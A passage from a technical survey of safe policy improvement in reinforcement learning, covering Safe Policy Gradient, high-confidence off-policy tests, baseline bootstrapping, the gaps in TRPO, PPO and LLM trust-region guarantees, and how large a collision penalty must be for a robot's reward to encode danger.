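The smoothness constant L can be computed before the first trial. For a Gaussian policy with γ = 0.9 and R, M and σ all equal to 1, it is about 1,350. Papini and colleagues' experiments use a sharper constant, published by Yuan and colleagues in 2021, that omits the ξ₁ term and gives 200 for the same values. Both constants are proportional to R, so a large collision penalty forces smaller steps.

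For any change of parameters Δθ, the limit on the slope gives

J(θ + Δθ) − J(θ) ≥ ∇J(θ)·Δθ − (L/2)‖Δθ‖²

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. As in the bounds based on distances between policies, a quadratic penalty reduces a predicted gain. With the exact gradient and a step Δθ = α∇J(θ), the guaranteed gain is (α − α²L/2)‖∇J(θ)‖². It is positive for every α below 2/L and largest at α = 1/L, where it equals ‖∇J(θ)‖²/(2L).

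### Choosing the step and the batch together

Now replace the exact gradient with an estimate g from N trials. Papini and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of g is no longer than e = ε(δ)/√N, where ε(δ) is a known function. In the worst case the error points directly against the step, and the guaranteed gain becomes

α‖g‖(‖g‖ − e) − (L/2)α²‖g‖²

If e is as large as ‖g‖, no step has a guaranteed gain. An algorithm with a fixed batch size would then have to stop, possibly only because one estimate came out small. Papini and colleagues therefore let the batch size vary and maximise the guaranteed gain per trial. Write x for e/‖g‖. The best step for a given x is (1 − x)/L, with a guaranteed gain of (1 − x)²‖g‖²/(2L). Since the number of trials is proportional to 1/x², the gain per trial is proportional to x²(1 − x)², which is largest at x = 1/2. The algorithm should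 therefore collect data until the error is at most half the length of the estimated gradient:

α = 1/(2L), N = 4ε(δ)²/‖g‖²

Each update then gains at least ‖g‖²/(8L). The step size is constant, but the batch grows as the gradient shrinks, roughly quadrupling each time the gradient halves. A larger batch takes longer to collect, but the agent runs the current policy throughout, which the guarantee already covers.

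This rule is circular because N depends on a gradient estimate that comes from the same N trials. Safe Policy Gradient resolves this by collecting trials one at a time and checking after each whether the batch is large enough. Repeated checks create more chances to stop on a misleading estimate, so the algorithm divides update k's allowed failure probability, δₖ, among them, allotting δₖ/(i(i + 1)) to the check after trial i.

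The same device covers the whole of training. The user sets the failure probability of update k to

δₖ = δ/(k(k + 1))

The first update is allowed a failure probability of δ/2, the second δ/6 and the third δ/12. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), consecutive terms cancel and the sum never exceeds δ, however many updates there are. The required batch size depends on δₖ only through the logarithm of 1/δₖ, so it grows slowly. The hundredth update is allowed a failure probability 5,050 times smaller than the first, but for a gradient of the same size its batch is less than three times as large.

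The resulting theorem guarantees J(θₖ₊₁) − J(θₖ) ≥ ‖g‖²/(8L) ≥ 0 with probability at least 1 − δₖ. The paper's equation 34 states the improvement condition with the sign reversed, as J(θₖ) − J(θₖ₊₁) ≥ 0, which read literally would require the return never to rise. The theorem assumes that the gradient estimate is unbiased. Stopping every trial after a fixed number of steps biases the estimate by ignoring later rewards, so the paper describes a variant that removes this bias by drawing the length of each trial at random.

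Papini and colleagues claim the first rigorous guarantee of monotonic improvement for updates along an estimated gradient. They say that an earlier bound for Gaussian policies (Pirotta and colleagues, 2013) applies only to updates along the exact gradient, although its formula contains the estimated one.

*Simulation-Aided Policy Tuning for Black-Box Robot Learning* (2024) replaces the worst-case error with a probability distribution over the true gradient. The quadratic bound guarantees that a step of 1/L along g is an improvement if the true gradient's component along g exceeds half the length of g. The algorithm updates only if this is probable enough and otherwise gathers more data. In one example from the paper, each component of the gradient has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.3, which makes the condition about 85% likely. With a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.1, it is only about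 59% likely, even though the gradient is less uncertain. The threshold applies to each update separately, so the chance of at least one bad update still grows as training continues.

### Allowing a limited drop

Weaker requirements need less data, and Safe Policy Gradient can enforce them too. One is the milestone constraint, which limits the drop from the best return so far:

J(θₖ₊₁) ≥ λ · max{J(θ₁), …, J(θₖ)}

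The paper uses λ in the opposite sense when it describes an experiment with λ = 0.1. It puts the floor at 90% of the best return so far, but the formula gives 10%. The paper's pseudocode matches the formula, as does its remark that λ = 0 corresponds to a method with no guarantee, so λ is best read as the fraction of the best return that the agent must keep.

The baseline version of the constraint replaces the best return so far with the return of a trusted policy. Both versions assume positive returns. With λ = 0.9 and a baseline return of −10, the floor is −9, which is higher than the baseline's return.

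Permitting a drop of Δ reduces the data needed. With a step of 1/L, the algorithm can stop collecting trials once the error is at most ‖g‖/2 + LΔ/‖g‖. This sum never falls below √(2LΔ), however small the gradient becomes, so the required batch size stays bounded as long as Δ stays above zero. Because the current return and the best return so far are not known exactly, the algorithm uses a cautiously low estimate of the current return and a cautiously high estimate of the best.

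The weaker requirement also means that the reward must penalize danger more heavily. If the first policy has a return of 10 and λ = 0.9, a later policy may have a return of 9. Every dangerous policy must therefore have a return below 9, whereas the original argument only required a return below 10.

### Experiments with Safe Policy Gradient

The first experiment was a one-dimensional control task in which the agent had to bring a number to zero with little effort. Each trial had ten steps, γ was 0.9 and the overall failure probability was 0.05. The policy was Gaussian, with L about 200. Papini and colleagues compared Safe Policy Gradient with AdaBatch, an earlier method that also adapts its batch size, and with a variant of Safe Policy Gradient that takes steps twice as large. They ran each method five times and computed the expected returns exactly, so a drop in their plots could not be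 sampling noise.

All the methods improved monotonically. Safe Policy Gradient learned faster than AdaBatch, mainly because its steps were more than 100 times larger in most updates. The variant with doubled steps reached a good policy sooner, but the original did better in the long run. The experiments used R = 1, which is doubtful because the task as described allows rewards of magnitude up to 2. With R = 2, L would be 400 and the doubled steps would exceed the largest step the theorem covers.

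Under the paper's formulas, the first update in this task needs at least 4.5 million/‖g‖² trials with a standard gradient estimator, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. That is at least 45,000 trials for a gradient of length 10 and 4.5 million for a gradient of length 1. In the second case, the guaranteed gain is about 0.0006, while returns in this task can reach 6.5 in magnitude.

The second experiment used cart-pole, a standard benchmark in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. Papini and colleagues ran Safe Policy Gradient with the milestone constraint at λ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and an overall failure probability of 0.2. They compared it with an ordinary policy-gradient method that used batches of 100 trials and the same step size but had no guarantee. Looser constraints led to faster learning. No method oscillated noticeably, including the one without a guarantee,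 and Papini and colleagues concluded that their settings were still over-conservative. Small steps alone seem to have been enough to prevent oscillation here, so the experiment is not evidence that the adaptive batches prevented any drop in the return.

### Testing a new policy on stored data

Safe Policy Gradient collects new trials before every update, but often an engineer has only a log of an existing policy's behaviour and wants to improve on that policy with little risk of doing worse. Thomas and colleagues address this case with high-confidence policy improvement. The user chooses a minimum return and a failure probability δ. The algorithm outputs either a new policy or "No Solution Found", and the probability that it outputs a policy with a return below the minimum is at most δ.

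The algorithm puts a fifth of the trials into a training set and the rest into a test set. It uses the training set to find one promising candidate and the test set to compute a lower limit on that candidate's return. The candidate passes if the limit is at or above the minimum. The algorithm tests only one candidate because each test can approve a bad policy by chance, with probability up to δ, so testing two could raise the probability of an error to 2δ.

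The test uses importance sampling to estimate the candidate's return without running the candidate. It multiplies the total reward of each stored trial by a weight, which is the probability of the trial's actions under the candidate divided by their probability under the old policy. Suppose the delivery robot took the lobby on 10% of its past deliveries and the candidate would take it on 20%. Each lobby delivery in the log gets a weight of 2, and each corridor delivery a weight of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The average of the weighted rewards is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's return.

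In longer trials, the weights of the individual actions multiply. If each of ten actions is twice as likely under the candidate, the trial gets a weight of 1,024, and a few such trials can dominate the average. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a method from a companion paper, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). The method rescales returns to between 0 and 1 and caps the weighted returns. Capping can only lower the average, so the lower limit remains valid.

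This limit is reliable but very cautious. Thomas and colleagues also offer two tighter limits, which they call semi-safe because they rely on approximations. One treats the average as normally distributed. The other, the bootstrap, estimates how much the average varies by repeatedly resampling the data. In Mountain Car, a benchmark in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the algorithm first improved the policy after 900 trials with the cautious limit, or 400 with a better search for candidates. With the bootstrap, it needed as few as 50. Across Mountain Car, the grid and a marketing task based on real company data, the algorithm wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases, although the allowed error rate was 5%.

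The guarantee depends on the environment staying the same between logging and deployment, and on knowing the probabilities with which the old policies chose their actions. It does not require the agent to observe the full state. In the experiments, the minimum was an estimate of the initial policy's return, so if that estimate is too low, a policy can pass the test and still be worse than the initial one.

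Thomas and colleagues also describe a version that collects new data with each approved policy and then searches again. They stated that the probability of approving at least one bad policy in k rounds is at most 2δ, which *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and is no longer informative. Using a smaller δ in each successive round, as in Safe Policy Gradient, would avoid this. The original experiments also reused test data from earlier rounds, and for that variant the strict guarantee covers only the first change of policy.

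*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies this kind of test to self-driving. The agent adopts a candidate policy only if a bootstrap lower limit on its return exceeds the estimated return of the current policy. This is meant to produce monotonic improvement, since each new policy raises the return that the next candidate must exceed. But the estimate for the current policy includes no margin for error, and the bootstrap limit is only semi-safe.

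Like the exact bounds, all these tests take the reward as given. If the robot's log records no penalty for collisions, more data will only lead the test to approve the lobby with higher statistical confidence.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) limits how the new policy can differ from the baseline. Its algorithm counts how often the log contains each action in each state. Where the count is below a threshold, N∧, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability in each state to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

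A threshold as low as 10 offers some protection but no strong guarantee. In the version of the robot example with an added express route and w = 20, the baseline took the corridor 85 times, the lobby 12 times and the express route 3 times in a log of 100 deliveries, in line with its probabilities. With a threshold of 10, the new policy keeps the express route at 3% and gives the other 97% to the corridor or the lobby, whichever looks better in the log. The corridor is actually better, but there is a 28% chance that the 12 lobby trips included no collision, in which case the new policy takes the lobby 97% of the time and the return falls from 0.91 to 0.06.

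Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return is no more than ζ below the baseline's. For n states, m actions and returns no larger than V in size,

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) · √[(2/N∧) · log(2nm·2ⁿ/δ)] − (estimated improvement)

The printed theorem has the logarithm outside the square root. This appears to be a misprint, since the paper's formula for the required number of records implies that the logarithm belongs inside. The paper's main experiment used a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, with γ = 0.95 and no return above 1. With N∧ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the first term of ζ is about 181, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of every action the algorithm is free to change.

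Baseline bootstrapping performed far better than its bound suggests. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each setting and measured the average return of the worst 1% of the resulting policies. An ordinary algorithm that optimised against the logged data improved the average return, but it frequently produced catastrophic policies, even from large datasets. The log contained only one or two examples of some actions that the baseline rarely took, and the algorithm favoured those that had succeeded by chance. With thresholds of 10 to 20, baseline bootstrapping mostly stayed at or above the baseline even in the worst 1% of cases, but it was too cautious when the baseline was poor and easy to improve.

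A variant can also lower the probability of rarely tried actions, but never raise it. This variant loses the theoretical guarantee but was usually safer in the experiments, because actions that the baseline seldom takes tend to be worse than average. The advantage disappeared when the data came from a random policy. Laroche and colleagues also trained a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter, using a measure of similarity between stored states in place of exact counts. The resulting policies beat the baseline, but the theorem covers only finite sets of states with exact counts.

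| Method | Return it protects | What it must know in advance | What it does with too little data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Policy Gradient | The previous policy's | Largest reward; limits on how fast the policy changes with its parameters | Collects more trials |
| High-confidence policy improvement | A minimum that the user sets | Action probabilities of the policies behind the log | Outputs no new policy |
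| Baseline bootstrapping | The baseline's, minus ζ | The baseline policy; a finite set of states | Copies the baseline |

Of the two methods for stored data, importance sampling needs no model of the environment and works with infinitely many states, but Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the data it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Baseline bootstrapping scales better with task length, but its theory assumes that the baseline collected the data.

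Recent extensions try to reduce the data needed or add other protections. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known relationships between transition probabilities in different parts of the environment, so that a record from one state can also improve the estimates for others. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines safe policy improvement with a shield, which blocks actions whose risk is too high. The shield uses its own definition of danger, so it can block a harmful action even if the reward does not penalise it. The paper still describes the data requirement for a full guarantee as substantial.

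## Where deep learning methods lose the guarantee

Methods with a complete proof take small steps and need very large batches, which makes them impractical for large neural networks. The two best-known practical algorithms, TRPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), start from the improvement bound but replace parts of it with quantities that are easier to compute or allow larger steps. The theorem does not cover the resulting algorithms.

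### What TRPO changes

Monotonic improvement follows because the true gain is at least M(π′), the surrogate minus the penalty, and M(π′) is at least zero. TRPO instead maximises the surrogate without the penalty and caps the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. Schulman and colleagues set the cap at 0.01 in their robot experiments.

The fixed cap breaks the second half of the argument. A penalty makes the algorithm stop early when there is little to gain, but a cap lets it move to the edge of the trust region as long as the surrogate keeps rising. With γ = 0.99, a KL divergence of 0.01 gives a penalty of 198ε even with the smaller constant of 2, where ε is the largest advantage of any action. The update's surrogate gain is at most about 14ε, so M, the gain minus the penalty, is far below zero. Schulman and colleagues preferred the cap to a smaller penalty because the penalty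 was hard to tune. In their experiments, an older method with a fixed penalty coefficient never learned to hop or walk forward, even with the best of several step sizes, while TRPO learned both.

Averaging the KL divergence over states breaks the first half, because the average ignores states that the old policy never visits. In the two-ramp example, the old policy's data contain no run with a hot motor. A neural network uses the same weights in every state, and an update can therefore change its behaviour in states outside the data. Suppose the new policy climbs fast with probability α when the motor is cool and always climbs fast when it is hot. The surrogate still predicts a gain of 2α, but the true change is

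α + (1 − α)·α − 10α = −8α − α²

which is negative for every positive α. A cap of 0.01 on the average KL divergence permits an α of about 0.01. The surrogate then predicts a gain of 0.02, and the return falls by 0.08. A cap on the largest divergence would have ruled this update out. The bound of Achiam and colleagues does use an average distance, but its penalty also contains the new policy's largest average advantage in any state. Here that is 10, in a state that the algorithm has never seen.

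Schulman and colleagues compared limiting the average KL divergence between successive policies with limiting the maximum on cart-pole, the only task on which they could enforce the maximum. The two versions performed similarly, though the one that limited the maximum learned somewhat more slowly. The cart-pole policy had only six parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about large networks.

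TRPO calculates an update by treating the surrogate as linear in the network's weights and the KL divergence as quadratic. Both approximations hold only near the old policy, so the calculated step can exceed the cap. A line search then shortens the step until the surrogate improves and the KL divergence estimated from the sampled data is within the cap. The proof requires only that M(π′) ≥ 0, not that M is maximized exactly, but the line search does not check the value of M.

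TRPO also has to estimate the advantages from a batch of trials, so an update's estimated M can be positive when its true M is negative. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that their theory ignores this error, and say that Kakade and Langford's treatment of it would also apply to their method. Safe Policy Gradient enlarges the batch until the error is small enough, but TRPO does not.

"Trust Region Policy Optimization" (2015) claims only that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement" despite these approximations. Its robot learning curves average five runs, so they could hide a drop in a single run.

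### Ratio clipping in PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) replaced TRPO's cap with a simpler device. For each action in the data, let r be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let Â be its estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(r·Â, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c)·Â)

where "clip" moves any r outside the range to the nearest end of it. With a typical c of 0.2, the objective rewards the algorithm for making a good action up to 20% more likely, and any further increase earns nothing. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region that avoids TRPO's more expensive second-order calculations.

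The clipped objective is never larger than the surrogate, so the 2017 paper calls it a pessimistic bound. But the proof requires a lower bound on the gain in return. The surrogate can exceed that gain, as it does on the two ramps, so the clipped objective may exceed it too.

Clipping also removes the incentive to move the ratio further but doesn't limit how far it can go. Once a good action's ratio passes 1.2, its term in the objective is flat and no longer affects the update, even if other actions in the batch change the shared weights and push the ratio higher.

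Even a strictly enforced range would be too wide to guarantee improvement. The total variation distance in a state is half the average of |r − 1| over the old policy's actions, where r is the ratio. If every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the distance could still reach 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the bound of Schulman and colleagues cannot guarantee any improvement unless the distance is below 0.0051. Enforcing that limit through the range would require a c of about 0.01.

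### Early tests of the theory

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examined whether these algorithms work for the reasons their theory gives. It found that the surrogate did not match the true reward landscape. The learned value functions, which the algorithms use to estimate advantages, did not fit the true value functions, and the estimated gradients correlated poorly with the true gradient. The estimates that go into the bound were therefore unreliable, as was the surrogate that the algorithms optimize in its place.

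Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from details that appear only in the code or as side remarks in the papers. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they also found that PPO performed just as well without clipping, and that TRPO matched PPO once it included the same details. Clipping was apparently not what made PPO successful on those tasks.

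The survey also describes a coding error that biases the advantages. Many simulations stop after a fixed number of steps, and some programs treat reaching this limit as a failure. If a balanced pole earns 1 per step and γ is 0.99, a state in which the pole would stay up indefinitely is worth 100, but these programs assign a value of 0 to everything after the time limit. Larger batches do not correct this error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, advises engineers to monitor the KL divergence during PPO training because the policy can change destructively despite clipping.

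### Why the classical bound fails for long responses

Language-model training adds another difficulty because one program, the inference engine, generates the responses and another updates the weights. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists several causes. The programs use different numerical precision and order their calculations differently, and the inference engine may still be using older weights. Rounding differences also matter in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, because a tiny one can change which subnetworks the model uses. The "old policy" in the bound must therefore be the inference engine's policy, since that is the one that generated the data.

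Li and colleagues consider responses of T tokens that receive a single reward between 0 and 1, without discounting. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the two policies at any token. The surrogate's error at token t comes from evaluating the new policy on text that the old policy wrote. Its size depends on two factors:

- The distributions of the text so far differ by at most (t − 1)D, because each of the t − 1 earlier tokens gives the policies another chance to diverge.
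- The new policy's average advantage at token t is at most 2D in size, as in the proof of Schulman and colleagues.

The error at token t is at most twice the product of these two factors, or 4(t − 1)D². Adding this up over all the tokens gives

error ≤ 2T(T − 1)D²

which is also the bound that Qi and colleagues derive. It grows with the square of the length because it counts pairs of tokens, an earlier one where the policies diverge and a later one where the divergence matters. A response of T tokens has T(T − 1)/2 such pairs.

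Let κ be the largest KL divergence at any token. Since D² is at most κ/2, the error is at most T(T − 1)κ. With 4,096 tokens and κ = 0.0001, this limit is 1,677, but no update can change the expected reward by more than 1. For a 100-step task with the same κ, the limit is 0.99, so the classical bound is barely informative even at that length.

### How small the divergence would have to be

Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds by limiting the difference between the two distributions of text in other ways. KL divergences add up over tokens, and total variation distance grows at most with the square root of their sum, which replaces T² with T^1.5. Their "mixed" bounds use one distance for the entire response, so they grow only in proportion to T if that distance stays fixed. The table gives the results for 4,096 tokens and κ = 0.0001, with a KL divergence of 0.01 over the whole response. The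 last column also assumes that D is 0.005 and that S, the distance between the two distributions of complete responses, is 0.05.

| Bound | From KL divergences alone | With the distances D and S |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1,677 | 839 |
| Classical, with each text distance capped at 1 | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Square root of the summed KL divergence | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Mixed | 8.2 | 4.1 |

These settings already assume that most tokens hardly differ. If every token had a divergence of 0.0001, the total would be 0.41 instead of 0.01.

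The paper claims the first non-vacuous guarantees of monotonic improvement for long responses, but the best figure in its example is still above 1. At 4,096 tokens, the mixed bound based on distances, 4TDS, would fall below 1 if D and S both shrank by slightly more than half. The mixed bound based on KL divergences would fall below 1 if both divergences shrank by a factor of just over eight. If the divergences stayed the same, responses would have to be shorter than 1,000 tokens for the first bound to fall below 1 and shorter than 500 for the second.

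A bound below 1 still does not guarantee an improvement, because the surrogate gain must exceed the bound. The true gain can never exceed S, since the reward lies between 0 and 1. In the example, the surrogate gain would have to exceed 4.1, more than 80 times the largest possible true gain of 0.05. If the surrogate gain is at most S, the mixed bound can guarantee an improvement only when 4TD is below 1. For 4,096 tokens, D must then be below 0.00006, about 1/80 of its value in the example.

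Such a small D may be impossible even before the first update. Li and colleagues describe routing changes in mixture-of-experts models that move a token's probability between 0.9 and 0.001. One such change makes D about 0.9.

### What masking whole responses achieves

Trust Region Masking is meant to enforce the condition on κ. It calculates the exact KL divergence at each token of every response in a batch. If the divergence at any token exceeds a chosen threshold, the algorithm excludes the whole response from the update.

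The theorem assumes that the divergence between the two policies stays below the threshold in every context they can reach, including contexts outside the batch. Masking cannot ensure this, because it changes which responses affect the update but not the policies themselves. Li and colleagues make this objection to methods that mask single tokens, and they concede that it applies to their own method. The bound applies only if no response exceeds the threshold, in which case there is nothing to mask.

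The algorithm also checks the divergence before each gradient step, so the check does not cover the policy that step produces. The algorithm never tests whether the surrogate gain exceeds the bound.

Li and colleagues suggest using masking to remove responses that would have a large and unreliable effect on the update, and using the share of accepted responses to test whether the condition holds. They recommend keeping this share above 70%. But by their reasoning, a single rejected response shows that the condition fails, so a share of 70% is no evidence for the guarantee.

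They also offer a guarantee that doesn't require the condition. It subtracts three amounts from the surrogate gain on the accepted responses: the possible error on those responses, the share of rejected responses and S. This version can never certify an improvement. The true gain on the accepted responses is at most S, so the surrogate gain there is at most S plus the possible error. Subtracting both leaves at most zero, even if the algorithm rejects nothing. The formula can still give an upper limit on how much an update might lower the return.

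In the experiments, masking kept training stable for an 8-billion-parameter model learning to solve mathematics problems. The threshold was 0.05, 500 times looser than the κ in the worked example. For 4,096 tokens, a κ of 0.05 alone gives a bound of about 2,600, so the theorem does not explain why training remained stable.

### Proposals from 2026

Other recent papers also try to improve on clipping. Qi and colleagues point out that PPO measures the change in a whole distribution by the probability ratio of one sampled token. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is about 0.81, and clipping with c = 0.2 allows the change even though it moves 19% of the total probability. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, and clipping blocks any further increase even though the change moves only about 1%.

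Qi and colleagues' method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), blocks an update when the estimated distance between the two policies at a token exceeds a threshold and the update would move them further apart. Calculating the distance over the full vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version treats all the unsampled tokens as one. This estimate is never above the true distance and can be far below it. If the sampled token keeps a probability of 0.5 while the other 0.5 moves from one unsampled token to another, the estimate is 0 but the true distance is 0.5. Qi and colleagues prove an improvement bound for language models, but passing DPPO's check does not guarantee that the bound's condition holds.

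Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, extend the 2015 bound to a large family of divergences. Their theorem uses the largest divergence in any state and still requires a discount factor below 1. They conclude that keeping any of these divergences small enough guarantees improvement, but the limit depends on how much the surrogate can still gain, so a fixed threshold eventually becomes too large as the gains shrink. The theorem does not cover the algorithm they train, because that algorithm clips estimates from single sampled tokens, as PPO does. Its best version raised average scores by 50% in mathematics and 14% in coding compared with a standard method.

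*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the clipping range to the difficulty of the problem. The model answers each problem eight times. If only one answer is correct, the algorithm lets the probability of that answer rise further than it would if most answers were correct. The paper cites the 2015 guarantee as its motivation, but replaces the largest divergence with a batch average to make the calculation practical. It does not prove that its own updates improve the return.

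Engineers often compress a model after training, so a guarantee from training may not cover the policy they deploy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, report that removing 20% of certain internal channels nearly destroyed an agent's performance on a simulated shopping task. They also prove a new theorem for policies subject to random disturbances, such as noise in their weights. An update improves the disturbed policy with probability at least 1 − β if the lower bound on the average improvement is at least √((1 − β)/β) times the standard deviation of the improvement. For a probability of at least 95% (β = 0.05), the bound must be about 4.4 times the standard deviation or more. The proof does not cover the practical algorithm, which estimates these quantities from samples and uses PPO's clipping.

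### Stable training without a valid guarantee

An algorithm may still train well even if no theorem covers it. The bounds describe the worst case over all environments and all updates of a given size, and a real update may be far from the worst case. TRPO produced walking and hopping policies using updates that its theorem did not cover. In the cart-pole experiment of Papini and colleagues, even the method without a guarantee did not oscillate noticeably.

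Qi and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for language models. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. Methods without a trust region collapsed, even at the very low learning rates common in this kind of training. DPPO remained stable and came close to 100%. It also remained stable in larger experiments with five model configurations, where competing methods often became unstable or collapsed.

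These collapses contrast with the earlier finding that PPO could do without clipping. One likely reason is the mismatch between the inference engine and the training program, which grew during the unstable runs. Qi and colleagues also found that the limit must apply to the distance from the policy that generated the data, as it does in the theoretical bound. When they instead measured the distance from probabilities recalculated by the training program, a previously stable run collapsed.

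But the limit could be much looser than the theorem's. Qi and colleagues stabilised an unstable method by blocking only the updates that lowered a token's probability by at least 0.5 after a poor response. These made up about 0.5% of updates or fewer. A threshold of 0.8 did not stabilise training. The changes still permitted were far larger than the theorem's bound allows, since it requires distances of about 0.001 for a response of 1,000 tokens.

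In all these experiments, "stable" means that training did not collapse, which is weaker than monotonic improvement. A reward curve can rise overall while individual updates lower the return, and measurement noise can hide small drops. The difference between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 also came from trial and error on one model and one set of problems, so an engineer with another model would have to search again. Some runs may collapse during that search, which is acceptable in a simulator or on mathematics problems but not on a robot among people.

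The safety argument requires only J(πₖ) ≥ J(π₀), so it still holds if the return drops by no more than it has already risen. The first updates have no earlier gains to offset a drop, so any drop takes the return below its starting value. An engineer using a practical method therefore has to measure the return of each new policy, allowing for sampling error, before the policy controls anything that matters.

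## What it takes for a reward to encode danger

Even an algorithm that never lowers the return keeps an agent safe only if danger lowers the return. Papini and colleagues take this as an assumption. To test it for a particular reward, it helps to write it as an inequality. Let C(π) be the expected harm under policy π, which for the delivery robot is its collision rate, and let d be the most harm the designers accept. The premise is then

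J(π) < J(π₀) for every policy π with C(π) > d

Every unsafe policy must have a strictly lower return than the first policy. Monotonic improvement permits updates that leave the return unchanged, so an algorithm could otherwise move to an unsafe policy that has the same return as the first.

A reward can penalise every collision and still not satisfy the premise, which requires an unsafe policy to score less than the starting policy. The penalty only ensures that a policy scores less than it would have without collisions. If the unsafe policy also delivers more, the reward for the extra deliveries can outweigh the penalties. With a penalty of 5 per collision, the robot loses an average of 0.5 per trip through the lobby but gains 1 from the faster delivery.

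### Deriving a sufficient penalty

Suppose the return has the form

J(π) = G(π) − wC(π)

where G is the expected benefit, meaning the return without the penalty, and w is the penalty for each unit of harm. Write G₀ and C₀ for the benefit and harm of the starting policy. If the return never falls, every later policy satisfies G − wC ≥ G₀ − wC₀. Solving for C gives C ≤ C₀ + (G − G₀)/w. The benefit can't exceed some ceiling Gmax, so

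C ≤ C₀ + (Gmax − G₀)/w

This keeps harm within the limit d whenever

w ≥ (Gmax − G₀)/(d − C₀)

The numerator is the most benefit the agent could ever gain, and the denominator is the amount of extra harm that the limit still allows. If the agent causes more extra harm than that, a penalty of this size subtracts more from the reward than the agent could ever gain.

To use the formula, designers need a starting policy strictly inside the limit, because C₀ = d would make the denominator zero. They also need an upper bound on the benefit, such as r_max/(1 − γ) if no step earns more than r_max before penalties. This bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 times r_max, even if no policy can earn r_max twice in a row.

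Under monotonic improvement, the limit on harm tightens as the agent learns. Once the return has reached J(πₖ), every later policy has harm of at most (Gmax − J(πₖ))/w. A baseline guarantee only keeps the return above the starting policy's, so its limit on harm stays fixed.

In tasks with many steps, the C in this derivation is discounted like the return. With γ = 0.99, a collision 500 steps into a run counts for about 0.7% of its penalty, so a penalty of 50 lowers the return by only about a third of a point. If the designers' limit applies equally to early and late collisions, the formula does not ensure that the limit is met.

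Reducing one kind of harm can also offset the penalty for increasing another. Suppose the robot scratches the wall on 5% of its corridor trips, and the designers subtract 10 for each scratch. Avoiding scratches would raise the robot's return by 0.5, which could offset the penalty for more collisions just as extra benefit would. The numerator of the formula therefore has to include the starting policy's penalties for every other kind of harm.

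### The robot's penalty

The robot starts by always taking the corridor, so G₀ = 1 and C₀ = 0. Its collision limit d is 0.02. The table gives the average reward per delivery on each route for several values of w.

| Penalty w | Corridor | Lobby | Express route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 50 | 1 | −3 | −2.5 |
| 200 | 1 | −18 | −25 |

When only the corridor and the lobby are available and the penalty w is 5, improving the return moves the robot into the lobby and over its collision limit. At w = 10, the two routes and every mixture of them have the same return, so an algorithm could drift from always using the corridor to always using the lobby without any update lowering the return. Above 10, every policy that ever uses the lobby has a lower return than the starting policy, so the robot stays in the corridor.

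A penalty of 20 is twice that threshold, but it fails if the building has the express route, which scores 2 against the corridor's 1 even though 15% of trips on it end in a collision. Changing the set of available policies is enough to make the premise false, even with the same reward function and algorithm.

The formula gives w = (2 − 1)/0.02 = 50 without the express route and (5 − 1)/0.02 = 200 with it. Both are larger than necessary. The exact requirement is that, for every unsafe policy,

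w > (G(π) − G₀)/(C(π) − C₀)

The right-hand side is the extra benefit per extra collision, which is 1/0.1 = 10 for the lobby and 4/0.15 ≈ 26.7 for the express route. Mixtures of routes give values from 10 to about 26.7. The formula instead divides the largest possible gain by the smallest increase in harm that uses up the allowance. It therefore protects against a route with the benefit of the express route and a collision rate just above 0.02, although this building has no such route. Designers can use the smaller penalty if they have measured every route, but they have to allow for the worst case if they know only the ceiling on the benefit.

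The requirement that the robot start strictly inside the limit also matters in practice. Suppose it starts by taking the lobby on one delivery in five. Its collision rate is exactly 0.02, which is still safe, and its benefit is 1.2. If it switches to taking the express route on 13.4% of deliveries and the corridor on the rest, its benefit rises by 0.336 to 1.536 and its collision rate rises by only 0.0001 to 0.0201, so only a penalty above 3,360 would rule out the switch. A slightly smaller share of express deliveries would exceed the limit by even less and require an even larger penalty, so no finite w rules out all of these unsafe policies.

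### What a large penalty costs

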